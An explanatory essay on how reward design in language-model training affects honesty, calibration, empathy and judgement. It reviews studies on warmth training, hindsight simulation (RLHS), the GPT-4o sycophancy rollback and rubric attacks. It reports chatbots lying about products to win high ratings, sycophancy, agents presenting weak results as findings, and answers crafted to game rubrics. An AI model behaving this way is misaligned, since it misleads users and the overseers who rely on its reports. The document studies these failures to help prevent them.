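| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Empathy in counselling (CounselBench, 1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 |

The models trained on unaltered replies lost as much accuracy as the warm ones. Some of the 7.4-point gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found between the warm models and the original models may therefore come from training on such conversations, whether or not the replies are warm.

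It is less clear why one control lost accuracy and the other didn't. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which gives a model more opportunity to lose what it had learned. Their unaltered replies also came from older versions of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The finding that warm training does worse than cold training on the same conversations still holds after the reply.

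The finding about false beliefs also still stands, because Shi and colleagues didn't repeat that test. They measured sycophancy mainly with opinion questions, on which the original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so there was little room for warmth to make them more sycophantic.

The reply is more convincing about how to avoid losing factual accuracy. The researchers built a smaller training set from material similar to the tests, and with this set, even training on uniformly warm responses lowered scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA by at most 3 points. But all three models' scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 9 to 23 points. When the tone varied with the subject (direct for mathematics, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support), every model was more honest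 than under uniform warmth, although two of the three still scored below their original versions.

This smaller set had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the data. It supports the claim that warmth doesn't have to damage factual recall. The paper's broader claim that warmth is "not the root cause" is too strong, because the decline in honesty remains unexplained.

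### Rewarding empathy with reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues also ran one reinforcement learning experiment, which they call preliminary, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 prompts. A judging model gave each response three scores, for showing an understanding of the user's situation, expressing warmth and meeting the user's unspoken need. The reward combined these scores with a harmonic mean, so a high score on one couldn't fully make up for a low score on another. Smaller terms in the reward discouraged excessive length and encouraged general quality, including accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check accuracy against.

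| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 35% | 29% |
| Questions on which the model didn't side with the user | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Empathy improved, but sycophancy was almost total both before and after training. The fall in honesty amounts to seven or eight of the 125 test items. Scores on grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions didn't change, and medical knowledge improved slightly. The experiment used one model and one run, with no comparison run that rewarded something other than empathy, so it can't show that the empathy reward caused the losses. The researchers criticise the earlier warmth study for the same gap.

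Their work on measuring empathy may be more useful to a developer. Annotators used the rating scale differently but tended to agree on which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. GRPO needs only such relative judgements, because it compares answers to the same prompt. *Echo-N1* already uses a comparison, rewarding a reply only if a model rates it as more likely to be empathetic than a reference reply.

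In tests by Shi and colleagues, the best model judge matched people's ordering of replies 80% of the time. GPT models had written those replies to differ in empathy. Answers in a training group would often differ less, which would make them harder to rank. To reward tact, a developer would also have to compare replies that convey the same facts, as the two replies to the grieving son do. Otherwise the judge might favour a reply that seems kinder only because it leaves out the bad news.

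## Consequences that arrive after the score is given

A reply to the grieving son could comfort him tonight and leave him feeling guiltier a month later. Reinforcement learning would normally capture only the first effect, because each batch of answers needs scores before the updated model can write the next one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so waiting a week for outcomes at each step would have taken 200 years. Developers could wait just once by collecting a huge batch of answers, but the model would soon change so much in training that they would learn little from the scores about any new mistakes.

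Using old records, as the hospital project *CLR-voyance* does, avoids the wait for outcomes, but the records show only what happened after the treatment doctors chose. If the model recommends a different treatment, nobody knows how it would have turned out.

Effects on other people are a separate problem. When someone asks for help with an angry message to their sister, the sister never rates the reply, and delaying the score wouldn't change that.

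### One sale, scored twice

Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A shop sells one for $950 without 8K and one for $1,440 with it. In one case, a chatbot falsely says that the $950 set has 8K, and the shopper buys it. In another, the chatbot recommends the $1,440 set, and the shopper buys that one.

The ratings in the table are invented. The value after delivery follows a formula from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). An unsuitable product scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

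| Reply | Rating when the chat ends (1 to 5) | Advantage | Value after delivery | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about the $950 set | 5 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Honest advice to buy the $1,440 set | 4 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |

The early rating accurately records how satisfied the shopper was at the time, but training on it makes the false claim more likely. Training on the later value makes the claim less likely.

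### Why early ratings reward false hopes

Liang and colleagues argue that anyone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Let $U(s)$ be the benefit to the user if the facts are $s$. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating measure

$$V_{\text{early}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{late}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

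Here $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation, and $P$ is a prediction by a model that hasn't seen the conversation. A chatbot can raise $V_{\text{early}}$ by steering the user to a better product or by making $b$ more optimistic, but only better choices raise $V_{\text{late}}$. If a false claim makes the shopper 95% sure, rather than 30% sure, that the $950 set has 8K, the benefit the shopper expects from buying it rises from −0.4 to +0.9, even though the set hasn't changed.

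Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), therefore simulates the outcome before collecting the rating. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played a customer with one firm requirement. The customer consulted the chatbots of two shops, bought something or left, and said which shop had served it better. For ordinary feedback, the customer compared the shops right after the conversations, while for RLHS it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 such comparisons to train small chatbots, which could see a table of product features that the customers couldn't.

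With early feedback, one chatbot reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value of the customers' decisions fell to −0.71. Since no decision can score below −1, at least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41 but the value was 0.18. The value declined steadily during training on early feedback, so the training made decisions worse rather than just failing to improve them. The same happened with restaurant recommendations and course advice.

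The effects also spread beyond shopping. When a second chatbot was trained only on the shopping task, its accuracy at spotting made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50% with early feedback but was 58% with hindsight.

### What people thought after learning the truth

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on early feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a short menu, read the chatbot's prewritten replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and the buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

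| Measure | Trained on early feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The later differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance, though ten scenarios are a small sample of possible purchases.

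Participants gave the "later" rating within minutes, since the whole session took about five. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the product. The experiment shows how people's ratings change when they learn a fact that the chatbot had misrepresented. It doesn't show how they would feel after a year with a disappointing television or career, which is harder to find out.

### A simulator that has to be right

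Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can make mistakes, but argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort its predictions because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. This removes the reward for persuading the simulator, but a chatbot can still benefit from a mistake it didn't cause. If the simulator wrongly assumes that cheap dishwashers last ten years, training will favour recommending them.

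The researchers tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the much smaller model underlying the chatbot. The average value of customers' decisions fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from early feedback. This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than predicting whether someone will be glad in five years that they left their job, because the product table already recorded whether a television had 8K.

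In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 human participants in all ten scenarios, and its purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. That supports using the model to imitate customers' reactions, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict consequences.

Even a correct simulation can leave out what matters. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and found that it had the racks, but never learned about the cheaper one. Under the formula, the purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1. The researchers also tested a version in which the customer sees all the hidden information, which real customers rarely do.

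The length of the simulation also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that a long enough simulation brings the evaluator's choices arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw every consequence. If each day's benefits count $\gamma$ times as much as the previous day's, the part of the total that comes after $N$ days can be as large as a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the full range. With $\gamma=0.99$, that fraction is 73% after a month and 2.5% after a year. A buyer can find out whether a television has 8K once it is delivered, but a month of simulated events may reveal very little about the consequences of a divorce or a change of career.

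### An update that users liked

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o brought the same problem to a product that about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In its fuller account, OpenAI explains why its checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous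 version, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new training reward. If users enjoy flattery at first, both the reward and the trial will favour it. But OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks, so we know that short-term approval entered training but not how much of the damage it caused.

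A thumbs-up is a person's overall reaction, given early, so no objective check was involved here. Whether a customer returns a television within 30 days can be checked objectively, but only later. Scoring early is therefore a separate cause of lost qualities, and replacing a checklist with human judgement won't fix it if people still judge straight away. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future, but didn't explain how it would measure it.

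### Tasks that a model can attempt a thousand times

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that waiting for the real outcome wouldn't be enough for current training methods. He says a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that a model can make many parallel attempts from the same starting point in a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

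Patel's main example is computer use, where he saw much slower progress than in coding, even though a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the software for a coding task, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its real checkout page. Developers can build replicas of websites, and Patel expects this to become much easier as models get better at coding. Starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign is harder to replicate. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election to test the effect of changing one speech.

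Delayed outcomes are especially hard to use with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. A patient can follow only one treatment plan, so a developer using real outcomes would have to compare different patients, whose health and luck also differ. If one piece of advice succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, the developer would need about 800 people for each before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If the policy is updated at every step, it would have changed many times before those results were in.

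Some products learn from real use. Cursor, a coding tool, handles more than 400 million autocomplete requests a day and trains its model on which suggested edits programmers accept. This works because the signal is immediate and the task is the same for everyone. But acceptance doesn't show whether an edit will cause a fault a month later.

Patel also suggests that a model could build its own simulation of a user's work and practise in it, which would require accurate predictions, as RLHS does. Patel imagines an agent in late 2027 that works with someone for a week, gets a thumbs up or down, and learns from the whole week. The feedback would then cover days instead of minutes, but it would still be based on the user's approval.

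Patel has since become far more optimistic about AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI research resembles the well-scoped problems that models already solve in mathematics. Rapid progress on such problems is consistent with the June argument, since they are the tasks that a model can repeat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

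### Code that someone has to change later

Software is unusual because researchers can test some later consequences without waiting, by giving an agent a task that developers faced months later. Even so, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) finds that rewards for generating code from a description centre on whether the code works when run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes the use of real users' feedback as still largely passive, with developers extracting it from old logs for later rounds of training.

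Researchers have begun to measure the later harms, although the main studies test finished agents and don't use the results for training. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

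Most of this loss came from faults that were already there. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own code already failed hidden tests from earlier tasks. When the code passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better than on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance. Better tests at the time might therefore have prevented much of the later trouble. A consequence that seems delayed can be a present fault that the verifier missed, which could be found without waiting. But the typical human change in these sequences was only 17 lines long, so the study can't rule out problems that build up over years.

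*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compares four leading agents and finds that their success rates fell by as much as 13.1% when they built on agents' code instead of people's. Many standard measures of maintainability didn't explain the difference, while changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were among the clearest signals. A developer who added the standard measures to the reward might therefore be rewarding something easy to count instead of maintainability itself. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) finds that cleaner code didn't change whether agents finished their tasks but did reduce the footprint of their work.

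A more direct approach would be to have a second agent attempt the next task and add its success to the first agent's reward. This would take more computing time, but it would reward the first agent for writing code that is easy to build on, without anyone having to define that quality.

### Asking people again weeks later

Nobody can replay a person's life in this way. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. The companies would keep immediate preferences as the target for work such as coding and summarising, and use the new mode for relationships, habits and difficult decisions. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and they could always overrule it.

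One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship, and scoring each reply separately would not penalise this.

The paper proposes three kinds of training signal. The first, which would take the least effort, would score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or offering support without endorsing everything the user says. These scores would be quick to produce, but they are proxies, so researchers would first have to show that they predict better lives. The second would train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out and reward replies that improve the forecast. In one established version, these bonuses cancel out over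 the whole conversation, so the real outcome still determines which behaviour is best, and someone still has to collect data on it. The third, which would take the most effort, would compare whole conversations by whether users later felt less regret or more clarity.

For that last signal, companies could contact willing users days or weeks afterwards. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the answers for testing first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. They accept that such data would be noisy and sensitive, but argue that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. The paper reports no experiment, so whether any of these signals would work is unknown. Low regret can also mislead, as with the dishwasher buyer who never learned about the cheaper model.

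Following up with users also wouldn't show how the angry message affected the sister. Anderson and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that sycophantic AI made people less willing to act in others' interests and more dependent on the system. They propose limits on harm to third parties alongside the reward for users' well-being, but don't specify how a developer would measure that harm when the people affected never use the system.

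## Whether unchecked qualities improve along with checked ones

A quality may improve even if training doesn't reward it, contrary to the assumption behind rewards for users' later well-being, calibration and empathy. A model that gets better at reasoning might also get better at foreseeing how an angry message will affect the sister who receives it, even if no score measures the effect on her.

### What general ability might bring with it

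A gain in one skill can carry over to others, as when better reading helped Indian pupils in social studies. Pre-training has already exposed a language model to a great deal of tactful and cautious writing. Greater ability can also remove conflicts between qualities, for instance by making it easy to be both gentle and complete with the thyroid patient.

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on how AI speeds up AI development, notes that models once failed at explaining jokes, working out what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, but later became good at all three. It suggests that research taste, the sense of which problems and results matter, may improve in the same way. The essay also reports that many Anthropic staff thought code by the company's model Claude was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. They were judging whether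 another engineer could understand the code and build on it, which ordinary tests don't check.

But Anthropic doesn't say whether it rewarded readable code. If it did, the example shows only that rewarding a quality improves it. Most comparisons between successive commercial models have this weakness, because developers change the data, model size and rewards together. In controlled runs, where only the training under study changes, right-or-wrong rewards have worsened calibration on unfamiliar questions, and rubric training has lowered factual correctness. Those runs mostly used small models, though, and a more capable model might be able to score well without losing other qualities.

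A model may also have a skill but not use it unless asked. Kirichenko and colleagues found that some reasoning models expressed doubt while working but then gave a definite answer. Greater ability should help most where a model lacks the skill, as when it can't tell which symptoms matter to a patient, and less where it has the skill but training rewards other behavior.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

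Unchecked qualities might improve as fast as checked ones, improve more slowly, or get worse. An invented example shows how different these outcomes are, using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Suppose a model's horizon is 32 hours on checkable tasks and 4 hours on hard-to-check tasks. The checkable horizon doubles every four months, reaching 128 hours in eight months. The last column shows how long ago the checkable horizon equaled the current hard-to-check horizon.

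| Hard-to-check tasks | Horizon in eight months | Gap in hours, now and then | Delay, now and then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve as fast (double every 4 months) | 16 hours | 28, then 112 | 12 months, then 12 |
| Improve more slowly (double every 8 months) | 8 hours | 28, then 120 | 12 months, then 16 |
| Get worse (halve every 8 months) | 2 hours | 28, then 126 | 12 months, then 24 |

The gap in hours grows in every row, even the one where both abilities improve at the same rate. So a report that the gap is widening and a report that both abilities follow the same curve can both be true.

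Many qualities have no scale like this. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring the speed of AI progress requires a scale that is linear in the ability itself, whereas a benchmark score may only rank models correctly. If a tact score rises from 3 to 4 while a mathematics score rises from 60% to 80%, nobody can say which ability improved faster. It is easier to test whether a quality got worse, because that requires only a ranking, which readers can make by comparing the old model's replies with the new one's.

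### One curve or a lower one

Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The philosopher Toby Ord disagreed the same month, arguing that tasks whose results can't be verified follow a lower curve. A lower curve could mean that hard-to-check abilities arrive a year late, as in the first row of the table, or that they fall further and further behind, as in the second.

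Anthropic's main evidence is the success rate of Claude's coding sessions. The rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

Many of these tasks may have been open-ended only at the start. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the one setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody knew in advance what the answer would look like, but anyone could check it once Claude had found it, which is very different from judging whether a condolence letter was kind.

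A second test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed each model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had already been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

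The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that judgement improved, but it doesn't show that judgement is keeping pace with checkable skills. Over roughly the past year, the speedup Anthropic's models achieved on a small training program rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, and there is no common scale for comparing that with a gain of 13 percentage points in judgement. Anthropic says that large gaps persist when Claude has to choose goals. Its claim of improvement also covers only capabilities it can measure, which leaves out most of the qualities at issue here.

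### Research that experts had to judge

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point to an experiment that all three worked on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits.

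The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the budget unspent. A second model, running in different software on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways.

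The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research, so recognising weaknesses wasn't the main obstacle. Caveats normally show honesty about uncertainty, but here they partly substituted for better evidence.

Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. More importantly, the experiment covered only one point in time, so it can show a gap but not whether the gap is growing.

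METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It also reports progress on hard-to-score tasks. In one of these, models design new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. But METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

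This is decent evidence against the claim that research judgement is getting worse. It doesn't show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding, because "below the bar" and "above the bar" can be ranked but don't measure the rate of improvement.

Data from inside AI companies give a rate of improvement, but for real work in general rather than for unchecked qualities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of real tasks that models complete for staff at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which would fit the second row of the table. But much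 real work is checkable, and it is messy in other ways, so the gap may have other causes. Employees may also give models harder tasks as they come to trust them, which would hold the figure down.

### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting looks like a better test of honesty about uncertainty, because a good forecaster has to say how likely something is before anyone knows the answer. AI systems took the top two places in the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

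A separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026, ended in a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. So AI systems have quickly learned to put useful numbers on uncertain events.

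Forecasting is really a checked quality, though. Every question eventually gets an answer, so developers can score old forecasts and train or select systems on the results. The contests therefore show how quickly AI systems can improve at expressing uncertainty when their forecasts are scored, but provide much less evidence about what happens without scoring.

A good forecasting score doesn't even guarantee calibration, because knowing more also improves the score. Suppose half of a set of events will happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty of 0.25. Another forecaster sorts the events into two equal groups, one in which 85% happen and one in which 15% do, but gives them chances of 95% and 5%. This forecaster is overconfident by ten points on every event but has a lower average penalty, about 0.14. The logarithmic rule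 ranks the two forecasters the same way.

A patient asking about a lump usually doesn't request a probability, as a forecasting contest would, so the model can answer without mentioning its uncertainty. Nobody will check most of what it says in ordinary conversation, and training on users' approval encourages it to reassure them. A model could forecast elections very well and still tell this patient, without qualification, that there is nothing to worry about.

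### How measurement changes the gains and the harms

Researchers disagree about what RLVR damages partly because they measure different things. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that many of RLVR's reported gains are also less certain than they look, for three reasons.

First, papers often give the trained model more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries, so a fair comparison has to give both models the same number of tries. Differences in prompts and settings also affect scores. STILL-3-1.5B, a small model, scored 39.3% on the AIME 2024 problems according to its developers, about 8 points more than in the paper's standardised runs. Second, a trained model may score higher because it now guesses where it used to abstain. Third, some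 test questions may have been in the training data, so a right answer may reflect memory.

The harms depend just as much on how they are measured. The paper compares models' accuracy and calibration error on factual questions, counting only the questions that both models in a comparison attempted. The number of questions differs between the two model families, so only comparisons within a family are meaningful.

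| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B model trained to imitate reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B model trained with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Imitation alone removed most abstentions and worsened calibration in the Qwen family, while the DeepSeek model trained with reinforcement learning was better calibrated than its predecessor. Both results support the paper's statement that these effects are "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR".

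However, DeepSeek-R1's improvement may be smaller than it appears. The shared questions leave out those that R1 answered and V3 didn't, and the paper describes accuracy on such newly attempted questions as modest. An honest model might have declined to answer those questions. The count of unanswered questions is also a crude measure of honesty, because it includes any reply from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer. The paper's table marks fewer unanswered questions as better, although its text treats lost abstention as a drawback.

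The paper still describes RLVR as effective where answers can be checked. It recommends comparing models with equal numbers of attempts, reporting calibration and abstention alongside accuracy, screening for leaked test questions, and checking whether a judging model's verdicts stay the same after small changes in the setup. Changing only the random seed or the order of the options can shift a judge's scores by as much as the gains papers report.

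### Tracking a quality that nobody can score

Calibration and abstention are easier to track because an answer key is enough to measure both. Tact and research judgement are hard to track for the same reasons they are hard to reward. If a judging model's scores were wrong in training, they will be wrong in evaluation too, unless developers switch to a judge without the same fault.

Human experts are slow and disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review needed specialists and took days. They also cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult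 to establish.

A gradual decline is especially easy to miss when graders disagree. Suppose the share of a model's replies that are tactful falls from 70% to 65%. With perfect graders, a developer would need about 700 replies from each version for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If graders give the wrong verdict on one reply in five, the measured share falls only 3 points, from 62% to 59%, and the developer needs about 2,100 replies from each version. With only 700, the developer would usually find no clear change.

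## Proposals for supervising what cannot be checked

Developers can reward calibration with proper scoring rules when they have an answer key, and they can simulate some outcomes before collecting a rating. They usually have neither an answer key nor a reliable simulation for tact, good writing or research judgement. Researchers have proposed several ways to train for these qualities anyway, mostly by having one language model supervise another. Such a method might give the judging model information it lacked, such as an expert's own work, or help it make better use of what it already knows. Otherwise, it only moves the judgement to another model with its own blind spots.

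### Finding missing criteria

The method in *Chasing the Tail* improves rubrics before training starts, so it can't respond to behaviors the policy picks up later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to add criteria during training. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, compares eight pairs of answers and turns the differences it rates as important into new criteria. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and tested it on fixed rubrics that contained none of the new criteria. The resulting model did better than versions trained on unchanging human-written rubrics or on a judge's single rating.

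Fresh answers give some information about what the policy has started doing, but o3-mini still determines which differences matter. If it doesn't detect that replies have become colder, it won't write a criterion about coldness.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find gaps in a rubric before training by attacking it. An attacker writes a bad answer that meets every criterion. For example, if the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, the attacker can add that Paris is in Asia. A judge confirms that the flaw is serious, and a repairer rewrites the rubric to catch it. A reviewer then checks that the new version keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

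A single language model plays all four roles, so any improvement must come from knowledge it already had. The improvement is modest. On nine test sets with known preferences, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. When the attacker only described possible flaws without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%. Apparently the model recognises a bad answer more reliably than it can describe one in advance, much as the judges in *RubricBench* applied good criteria better than they wrote them.

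Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 76.5 to 78.7, compared with 78.0 using the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. Another model judged these results too.

For the patient with the thyroid lump, the attacker might write a cold reply that opens with a stock phrase of sympathy. If the judge detects the coldness, the repairer has a concrete failure to fix. But Yang and colleagues require each criterion to test one thing, stand on its own and not overlap with the others, and similar rules had already reduced tact to stock phrases.

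### Changing how criteria add up

Sadler complained that adding up scores lets strength in one area hide weakness in another, and the same problem affects training rubrics. Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, four of them about getting urgent care. An answer that misses the most important of those four but meets the other nine scores 0.9. An answer that meets all four but only three of the remaining six scores 0.7.

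*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes protocol-level rubrics, which group the criteria by stage of the consultation and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the six other criteria form two groups of three, the first answer now scores 0.6, because it gets nothing for the emergency. The second still scores 0.7 if its three criteria make up a complete group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

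The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the medical rubrics from RubricHub, the collection Mahmoud and colleagues had used. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed criteria and appropriateness with a separate set of physician-written criteria held out from training. One of the physicians' criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
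|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the decline in their own medical run to what the rubrics left out. These results suggest that adding up the points also contributed, since grouping the same criteria, unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. The model trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, while the model trained on protocol-level rubrics wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

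The result in the fourth row fits Sadler's view. A judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did about as well as the elaborate method, presumably because it could consider how the criteria combine. But every trained model in the table remained far less appropriate than the original. Group scores are still added together, so a long answer can offset a failure in one group with points from another. Also, a language model did the grading, although physicians had written the criteria.

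*Rubric Dropout* randomly ignores 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same remaining criteria for every answer to a prompt. On average this doesn't change which answers training favours, because dropping half the criteria halves each answer's expected lead over the group, and GRPO rescales the leads anyway. But it does add noise, especially when a lead comes from only a few criteria. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by two points on average, but the standard deviation is two points for the first answer and one for the second. The researchers suggest that this noise makes a trick aimed at a single criterion harder to learn, although they treat this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

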